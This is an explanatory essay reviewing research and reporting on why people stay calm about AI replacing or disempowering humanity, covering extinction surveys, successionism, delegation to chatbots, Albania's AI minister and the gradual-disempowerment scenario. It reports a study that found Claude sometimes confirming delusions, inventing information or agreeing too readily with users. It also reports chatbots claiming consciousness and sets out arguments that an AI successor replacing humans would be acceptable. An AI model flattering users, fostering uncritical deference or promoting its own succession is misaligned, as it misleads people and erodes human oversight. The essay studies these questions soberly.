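People can believe in a danger without seeing why it would be worse than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied judgements of human extinction among 2,507 Britons, Americans and Oxford University students. In their first study, of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad. The better these participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

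The main experiments adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as second and everyone dying as worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so anyone who mainly counts deaths should choose it. But humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people and cannot recover from losing everyone, so anyone who mainly cares about humanity's future should choose the second. Schubert and colleagues describe such a person as finding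 extinction "uniquely bad".

Only 23% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. Other randomly chosen groups each read a different version of the three outcomes. One version replaced the human victims with zebras. Another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them, which reduces the direct harm. A third kept the original outcomes but added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity, if it survived, would live on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

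| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Every increase over the original version was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans, which narrowly missed significance. Schubert and colleagues also gave the original version to people whose main cause was reducing extinction risk, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad.

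Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it. This seems right, although the researchers practically told participants what to think about by reminding them of the long term, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert adds that views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about it.

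The percentages exclude anyone who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order, which was 17% of the British sample for the original version. Some of them may have thought human extinction no great loss, which would make them especially relevant to a study of calm. But about 10% of those who read about zebras also gave an unexpected order, so much of the 17% was probably due to inattention.

### A painless replacement

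If AI systems replaced humanity without killing anyone, perhaps because people stopped having children, the closest match in these experiments would be the sterility version, which suggests two opposing effects. The replacement might cause little alarm, because people respond most readily to deaths and there would be none. But people may also notice the lost future more when they have no deaths to think about. Twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad when it came through sterility.

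Both effects can be real, because Schubert and colleagues asked only which of two differences was greater. A participant could consider universal sterility much less terrible than universal death and still judge the step from 80% to 100% to be the larger difference. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would mind a painless extinction more or less than a violent one.

The result for the very good future is also ambiguous. If people regret extinction because a wonderful future would be lost, then someone who expects AI to have that future instead may see little to regret. Later work suggests that most people would not accept AI as a substitute for humanity. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, suspected that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, and not only so that future people can live happy lives. Their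 participants preferred a long future with few people, such as one million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. Even a very happy AI civilisation could not satisfy a preference for the human species to last.

This evidence about replacement is indirect, because none of the outcomes involved AI or any other successor. In the version with a very good future, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, whereas an AI civilisation might preserve both. The experiments also didn't cover outcomes in which people stay alive but lose all say in how civilisation runs.

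*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

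This gives a simple explanation for much of the calm. A person can believe that humanity has a one-in-twenty chance of dying out this century, think that dreadful, and still put other things first. Giving people reasons did little to change this ranking. That is compatible with Schubert's view that opinions on extinction are unstable, because the two groups of researchers measured different things. A reminder can change which part of an imagined catastrophe people notice without raising extinction above concerns such as the cost of living or their children's schools.

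### A low opinion of people and governments

If people are calm about AI because they have a low opinion of humans, those who distrust others should turn to AI more often, and reminders of human failings should make AI more attractive. Rasmussen gave respondents one such reminder when it mentioned unhappiness with officials just before asking about government by AI.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, studied 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. For each of 30 situations, from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge, the students chose a guide from five options: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

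The sample is tiny, and the design produces some of the result. Three of the five options were human, so a student who distrusted all three could only choose a machine, even if they would have preferred to ask nobody.

*Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reviews research that offers better evidence. People in countries with high levels of corruption tend to support AI in decision-making more than people elsewhere. People also become more supportive of AI allocating medical resources after reading about racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes. The second finding is closer to a causal test, because the reading came before the change in opinion.

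People seem to favour AI partly because they think it has no interests of its own. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 participants to consider an AI that either made moral decisions or checked that others complied with moral rules. Participants preferred the checker, giving it an average score of 47, compared with 34 for the decision-maker. When explaining their answers, 35% of those who considered the checker mentioned that AI lacks ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the decision-maker. People who suspect officials of cheating may therefore want an AI to monitor those officials, which would hand over much less power than letting it govern.

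Distrust of officials can explain why people support handing civilisation over to AI, but supporting humanity's replacement by AI would require a low opinion of humanity as a whole. The closest evidence comes from Schubert and colleagues, who found a correlation between expecting a good future and thinking extinction bad, which suggests that people who are pessimistic about humanity mind its end less. On average, though, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better.

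### AI as descendants

Some people think of AI systems as humanity's children, who may rightly inherit the world. *Why They Disagree* gives one version of this view, in which extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because the disaster would kill everything on Earth and leave too little time for anything more meaningful to evolve.

If the idea explains public attitudes, people who see a mind in AI should feel less threatened by it and be less keen to stop its development. Survey answers do not fit this prediction well. Anthis and Pauketat (2024) report that 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, but 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The great majority in the same survey series also want sentient AI to be subservient, which most parents do not want their children to be.

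*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Each participant read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. An autonomous Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, for instance by stopping its calculations to read about the wind. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. Other participants read that Corion had no such ability. Everyone then rated Corion's mind and gave their views on AI in general.

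The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, and the second, with 256, varied only sentience. The table shows how much each description raised the average answer, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Answer | Autonomous Corion | Sentient Corion |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| People should treat AI well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
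| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Governments should ban advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied autonomy and sentience together. Autonomy still made AI seem more harmful, but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers in one experiment and 0.3% in the other. It had no effect on support for bans. Sentience no longer affected perceived harm in either experiment. It slightly reduced support for bans in the smaller experiment and had no effect in the larger one.

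Both descriptions did make participants more concerned about how people treat AI. If this concern led people to welcome AI successors, their sense of threat and support for bans should have fallen, but neither fell consistently. The experiments are a limited test of this idea, because a few facts about an invented assistant cannot create the attachment that some people feel to a chatbot after months of conversation, and because nobody asked participants whether AIs like Corion should succeed humans.

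Describing AI in human terms might also lead people to think of it as kin, or as more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles for the general public, about either language models or recommendation systems, which select what people see online. The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version of a sentence was that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the other was that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

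They measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control and whether AI would replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

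A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data fitted a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the change. Participants also lost confidence in safety testing, with a ratio of 37 to 1. This result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and the later ones may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. The data did not settle whether people became more afraid of losing control.

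An article's content therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least over a single sitting. Years of exposure to such language could still have an effect that Hou and colleagues had no way to detect.

### A story that makes the risk bearable

People can sometimes ease cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, by changing what they believe. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) uses this to explain the spread of successionism, the view that humanity's replacement by worthy AI systems would be acceptable or good.

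Kulveit identifies five sources of discomfort:

- Most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, and they also want to see themselves as good.
- The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, even if nobody dies.
- Extinction is dreadful to think about.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Centuries of experience have taught people that technology improves life, which conflicts with warnings about AI.

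People constantly recombine old ideas. Most combinations don't spread, but one that eases a common discomfort can, whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks successionism combines ideas and attitudes that already existed, including contempt for humanity, the wish to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, the image of AI as our children, the belief that progress is unstoppable, and admiration for the strong. An AI developer who combines them can see the work as heroic and in line with the course of history, and expect the future to be good. Chatbots may help such ideas spread, for example when they claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership between humans and AI.

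Kulveit thinks people more often resolve the discomfort in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is not that high or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first. His account therefore covers disbelief and resignation as well as approval.

He offers no measurements, but he predicts that the discomfort should grow as AGI comes nearer and be strongest among people socially close to its development. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI labs than outside, and should become more common over time. This pattern alone would not confirm the theory, because people who already like the idea of AI successors may choose to work in AI, and people in the field also hear more of the arguments.

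Several other findings would count against the theory. Successionists might be just as common among people with no connection to AI, they might have felt no conflict before adopting the view, or they might be as distressed as colleagues who rejected it. An experimenter could also make the conflict vivid to some AI developers and not to others. If the theory is right, the developers who felt the conflict more should become more sympathetic to successionism.

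The theory also doesn't easily explain why the roboticist Hans Moravec was already writing about machines as our "mind children" in the 1980s, when few people felt any pressure from approaching AGI. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads rather than who first had it. But he would then need to show that it has spread faster as the pressure has grown.

Some support comes from research on other beliefs about the end of the world. The psychologist Matthew Billet, in an interview reprinted in LatestLY's *American apocalypse*, said that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. Billet was not talking about AI developers, but one who expects a glorious successor would fit this description. Calm may also come first, since people who are naturally less anxious may find such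 beliefs easier to accept.

The main objection to this kind of explanation is that the reason a belief spreads does not show whether it is true. Someone might believe that smoking causes cancer mostly because it lets them feel superior to smokers, but smoking would still cause cancer. Kulveit accepts this and says at the start that he will not examine whether successionist claims are true. He also says he considers successionism false and dangerous, and he argues against it in an appendix.

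One reader replied that somebody could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The comparison is fair, since believing in a hidden catastrophe can also make a person feel heroic. Kulveit answered that he had some of the same concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to bring doom.

His theory could still matter to someone weighing successionism. If many AI developers would believe the comforting story whether or not it were true, their belief is no evidence for it, despite their knowledge of AI, but their arguments would still need an answer.

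### Inevitability

If people are calm because they think nobody can stop AI, they should support limits more once they believe that limits could work. The majority in the Blue Rose poll who would push a button to stop AI may include many of these resigned people, because the hypothetical button is certain to work.

Belief in inevitability has influenced some powerful people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often suggested that nobody could stop AI's development. William Dally of NVIDIA told the senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed proposals to pause AI development because he did not think a pause would happen. Since a pause would need senators' votes, a senator who reasons this way helps make his prediction come true.

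Research on beliefs about the end of the world suggests that a sense of control matters among the public too. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes Billet and colleagues' survey of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom agreed the world would end within their lifetime. People who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support measures against global threats, while those who felt they had some control themselves were more willing to accept drastic government action. Respondents who thought the end was near also supported more extreme action.

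These are correlations, and religious belief differs from technological fatalism in many ways. For example, a believer may trust that God will make things right, while someone who thinks superintelligence is unstoppable may not expect things to turn out well. Researchers could easily test the explanation directly by telling some participants about agreements that have restrained dangerous technologies, giving others something else to read, and comparing the two groups' support for limits on AI.

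### Hope of personal gain

If people are calm because they expect AI to make them richer, healthier or less busy, those who expect the most benefit should worry least. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that the main influences on how people interpret AI developments include their own attitudes and how useful they think AI is. Its statistical model describes which answers go together, so it cannot show that expecting a benefit causes calm. People who are calm for other reasons may notice the benefits more.

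Other surveys suggest that seeing benefits does little to remove concern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), majorities of Americans considered the benefits of advanced AI good reasons to develop it, but half thought it very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards. Just under one in ten wanted companies to develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The institute is a campaigning organisation, so these numbers deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the Rutgers survey, in which daily users, who presumably benefit from AI, were about as worried as everyone else.

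The hope of benefiting from AI could still explain calm among people with far more at stake than a typical user, such as investors in AI companies or patients waiting for a cure. Surveys of the general public include too few of these people to test this.

### What the experiments support

Psychological distance and the neglect of long-term consequences have the best experimental support. Making a risk personal makes it feel closer, and a short reminder of the future changes how people judge extinction, though the experiments that showed this were about satellites, science funding and unspecified catastrophes. The group that read about AI catastrophe provides some evidence specific to AI. Distrust of human institutions has more limited experimental support, and only as a reason to give AI particular tasks.

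There is little support for the idea that the general public sees AI as its descendants. Describing AI as sentient made people care more about its treatment but did not reliably make them less afraid of it or less willing to ban it. The idea may still describe a small group of committed successionists.

Kulveit's theory, fatalism and hope of personal gain are still conjectural explanations of calm. Each fits some survey answers or remarks by people in the industry, but no experiment described here changed people's discomfort, fatalism or expected gain and then measured whether they became more willing to let AI take over.

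## What people do when AI can decide for them

Fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision on a loan or a job application. But someone who rejects this in a poll can still ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner. People can follow AI's advice without accepting that AI has any right to decide, so in practice they may give it more control than they say they want it to have.

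### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

The most direct evidence about everyday delegation comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" people, which they define as leading people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

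The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports questionable beliefs or leaves them unchallenged | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
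| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

In a test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

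Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer still. The figures for value judgements and actions are better evidence about delegation, because reality distortion mostly consists of Claude agreeing too readily with what people already believe. Moderate or severe potential for action distortion appeared in 13,172 conversations (about 0.9%), and for value judgement distortion in 7,883 (about 0.5%).

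These averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude concerned software development, where few choices involve personal values. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was around 5% each for health and for society and culture.

Users generally invited Claude to make these decisions. Some asked it, over 50 to 100 exchanges, to write romantic messages word for word and to say how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Nearly everyone in the value judgement cases asked outright for a moral verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and few disputed the answer. A small number called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, sometimes as role play.

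People tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by regretting a message that Claude wrote, the share was well below average. People seem to enjoy delegating at the time but resent it if it goes badly. Signs of such actions appeared in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, though this figure can't include people who had regrets and never told Claude.

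AI companies use ratings like these in training, which might teach models to encourage delegation. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. People may have begun to delegate more, they may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

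None of this amounts to consent to a handover. Someone who lets Claude draft an email can change the draft, ignore it or stop using Claude, and the choice mostly affects their own life. People also ask friends what to text an ex, which doesn't mean they want those friends to hold political power. Sharma and colleagues did not compare deference to Claude with deference to friends or doctors. The conversations are better evidence of how little some people check AI's judgement, which experiments can measure more precisely.

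### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

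Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows how often those who consulted it accepted a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Condition | People with access to the chatbot | Wrong answers accepted |
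|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 238 | 79.8% |
| Second | No time limit | 257 | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 72.3% |
| Third | No payment or feedback | 212 | 80.0% |
| Third | Payment for right answers, with immediate feedback | 238 | 57.7% |

These rates overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that many people reach unaided. Accuracy is a fairer measure. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. A faulty chatbot thus lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% on average, against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

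Feedback also mattered in four experiments on repeated advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser before answering again. In the first experiment, 123 students were given an AI adviser that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they relied on the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as meaningful.

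Participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. They usually began by trusting the AI and became warier only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. This pattern may help reconcile two older findings that Jones and colleagues mention. Research from 2015 described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust computers too little, and research from 2019 described "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust them too much. People who trust a computer until they see it make an error could show either tendency, depending on when researchers test them.

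Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. Feedback is therefore probably more important than payment. Personality also matters, since people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted bad advice better in both Shaw and Nave's first experiment and the work by Jones and colleagues.

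Regular use of AI does not seem to teach people much about it. In the Rutgers University survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% among all adults.

Belief in an AI's abilities can affect a choice even when the AI offers no advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,305 people faced a version of Newcomb's paradox. In this thought experiment, a person can take either a box alone or the box plus a guaranteed sum. The box holds a larger prize only if a predictor expected the person to take it alone. Some participants who saw the AI as a capable predictor gave up the guaranteed reward, though the researchers had told them nothing about how reliable the AI was.

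Participants' trust in the chatbot in these experiments was reasonable. Good assistants are right about simple puzzles far more than half of the time, and participants had little reason to suspect that researchers had sabotaged this one. The results are more worrying for public decisions, where feedback is slow or never comes. A parole board, for example, cannot find out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended.

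### Albania's AI minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar that began as a chatbot on the government's public services website. IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported his promise that Diella would take over decisions on public tenders and make the process "100% incorruptible". A week later, the avatar addressed parliament on the chamber's screens and described itself as "constitutional" though not human, according to DW. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025).

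If Rama had kept that promise, Albania would actually have handed one area of government over to AI. But a decree of September 19 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the system, and Kayser-Bril judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was "not really part of the government". Five months after the announcement, Diella was still a chatbot. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, Diella had yet to take on its role in tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

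The agency that developed Diella is now at the centre of a corruption case. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and in December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against some of them. Bidders could still bribe the people who write Diella's instructions, so moving tenders to Diella would have given those officials more power. The actor Anila Bisha has also sued for €1 million. Shehu reports that she says she agreed to lend her face and voice to a chatbot, but not to a minister.

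Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court refused on October 8, 2026, but also ruled that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In effect, the appointment stood because it gave Diella no power. The court reasoned that the decrees had not created a new ministry, Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported the following month.

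AI can also influence politics without holding office. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. No decree gave AI this role and no court will review it, though members can still delete anything it writes. The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns whether many such uses could add up to a loss of power.

### How small delegations could add up

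Jan Kulveit, who also proposed the theory about why successionism spreads, set out this argument with several colleagues in 2025. They describe an outcome in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote. It could come about in four steps:

1. AI does more of the work. Companies that use cheaper or better AI outcompete those that rely on people, and the same pressure affects government offices and the makers of news and entertainment.
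2. Institutions depend less on people. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less need of citizens with jobs, and one with automated offices and armies has less need of willing staff.
3. People lose leverage. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey orders work because institutions need workers, customers and officials. Once they don't, such threats carry little weight.
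4. Institutions drift away from what people want. Losses in one area also make it harder to recover in another, since people with little economic weight may struggle to win laws that would protect them.

No step requires an AI to want power or disobey anyone. Chin and colleagues make the related point that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if AI doesn't gain it.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked with Kulveit on the original argument, add an earlier stage. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams adopt AI's judgements uncritically, and the teams still outperform people without AI, more and more work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. The experiments on wrong answers make this plausible for individuals, but they don't show that it happens across whole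 companies, which can check work in ways that one person solving puzzles cannot.

A society could go through all four steps even if most of its members opposed the result. Suppose every bank manager and customer would prefer people to decide on loans, but a bank can lend more cheaply if it lets AI decide. A manager who refuses to use AI loses customers to other banks, and a customer who insists on a human decision pays more without changing what other banks do. They would all vote for a rule requiring every bank to have people decide, but without one, each has a reason to accept AI decisions. Similar pressure may already exist at work, where 31% of employed Americans told the Rutgers University researchers that their job requires them to use AI.

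Decisions can also pass to AI while a human remains formally in charge. An official might assess 40 benefit claims a day, spending 12 minutes on each. If the department introduces AI recommendations and raises the load to 400 claims, the official has 72 seconds for each, which is enough time to overrule the AI only in the most obvious cases. The official still signs every decision, so the department can truthfully say that a human makes the final call, and people who accept AI's help but reject its authority may see no reason to object.

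### Whether people could take the decisions back

The simplest objection is that people can take back decisions they have delegated. A bank can rehire its loan officers, and a government can switch off a system that voters dislike. If control comes in levels, as Chin and colleagues argue, a country that lets AI decide on loans could keep the power to reverse that choice.

Revoking a delegation to AI becomes harder as people lose the skills to do without it. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy, in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing unaided. But not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if they have GPS. A society could also rebuild many skills if enough people could still teach them and the public put up with worse services for a few years. Revocation therefore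 remains possible for a long time, but voters would have to notice the problem and accept the disruption while they still had the leverage to insist on revocation.

Another objection is that laws can require human decisions. Albania's court has shown that judges can deny an AI minister any legal power, but a law that only requires a human signature would not help the official with 72 seconds per claim. An effective law would have to guarantee enough time for each case and feedback on earlier decisions, which improved people's judgement in the experiments. Such laws should work best where there is little competition, as in courts and benefit offices. A bank or an army that obeyed them could fall behind foreign rivals that did not.

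Critics can also dispute the link between being useful and having power. Pensioners do little paid work but are influential in many democracies because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after oil began to fund much of its government. Defenders can reply that Norway already had strong institutions and still needed workers and soldiers, and that many other states with large oil revenues are much less accountable to their citizens. No country has yet been able to do without most of its people, so history cannot show whether elections and courts would keep working if one could.

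AI might give ordinary people more leverage. A tenant with a capable assistant can challenge a landlord who has lawyers, and a voter can use one to find out what a 900-page bill would change. This would offset some of the losses in Kulveit's argument if ordinary people's assistants were about as capable as those of companies and governments, and worked for their users rather than for the companies that run them.

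## People who welcome an AI successor: their arguments and the replies

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, but some people in and around the AI industry want AI to replace humanity, or say they would not try to stop it. Several are eminent, and a reader who finds their conclusion shocking may still struggle to say which premise is false.

### From "mind children" to a "worthy successor"

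The roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", was an early enthusiast. In a 1989 article he predicted that humans had at most a century left, described himself as cheerful about it, and offered ideas for speeding up the change. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of such views, quotes him alongside several later computer scientists.

The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Musk disagreed and Page accused him of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of his own species. Party conversation is weak evidence of what Page would defend in print or what he thinks a decade later.

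Page also appears in David A. Price's October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, which Landymore summarises in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Price was surprised to meet AI leaders who did not see why human extinction would be so bad, because he had thought they all either expected to keep AI in line with human interests or feared that it would exterminate us. He calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". The most distinguished is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton told the newspaper that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, losing their place in it would be "OK".

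Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But Garry Tan, a supporter who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots, and one issue of the movement's newsletter calls human flourishing a core value. Truthdig suggests that such statements are marketing. Tan may mean what he wrote, though, since members of a loose movement can disagree with each other.

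Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox writer Sigal Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, along with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that influence US AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

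### Wanting replacement and not resisting it

People who welcome an AI successor differ in how strongly they advocate one. Moravec wanted to help AI replace humans. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, recommends replacement, with conditions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and is content with that, though he accepts it more than he advocates it.

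Sutton's position is harder to classify. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as extensions of our own civilisation. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that change should be voluntary and that people should try to make the future good. He also expects the successors to be either AI systems or AI-augmented humans, and augmentation need not involve replacement.

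Some guests at Faggella's symposium were transhumanists, who want to transform humanity with technology and perhaps eventually upload human minds to computers. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions but not to replace humans, who would live on with plenty of resources.

Truthdig puts many of these people into one "pro-extinctionist" camp. It points out that many transhumanists count intelligent machines descended from us as part of "humanity", so they can sincerely oppose human extinction and still accept a world without *Homo sapiens*. Survey questions about extinction need to account for this. But the label is too broad to be much use for counting successionists. It groups Musk with Page because Musk's company Neuralink wants to connect brains to AI.

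### Why the reporting cannot show how common the view is

Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that only a small number of people hold it, but that they are in very influential positions. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, has the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI. All three know people in the field, but none of them gives a figure for how many people hold the view.

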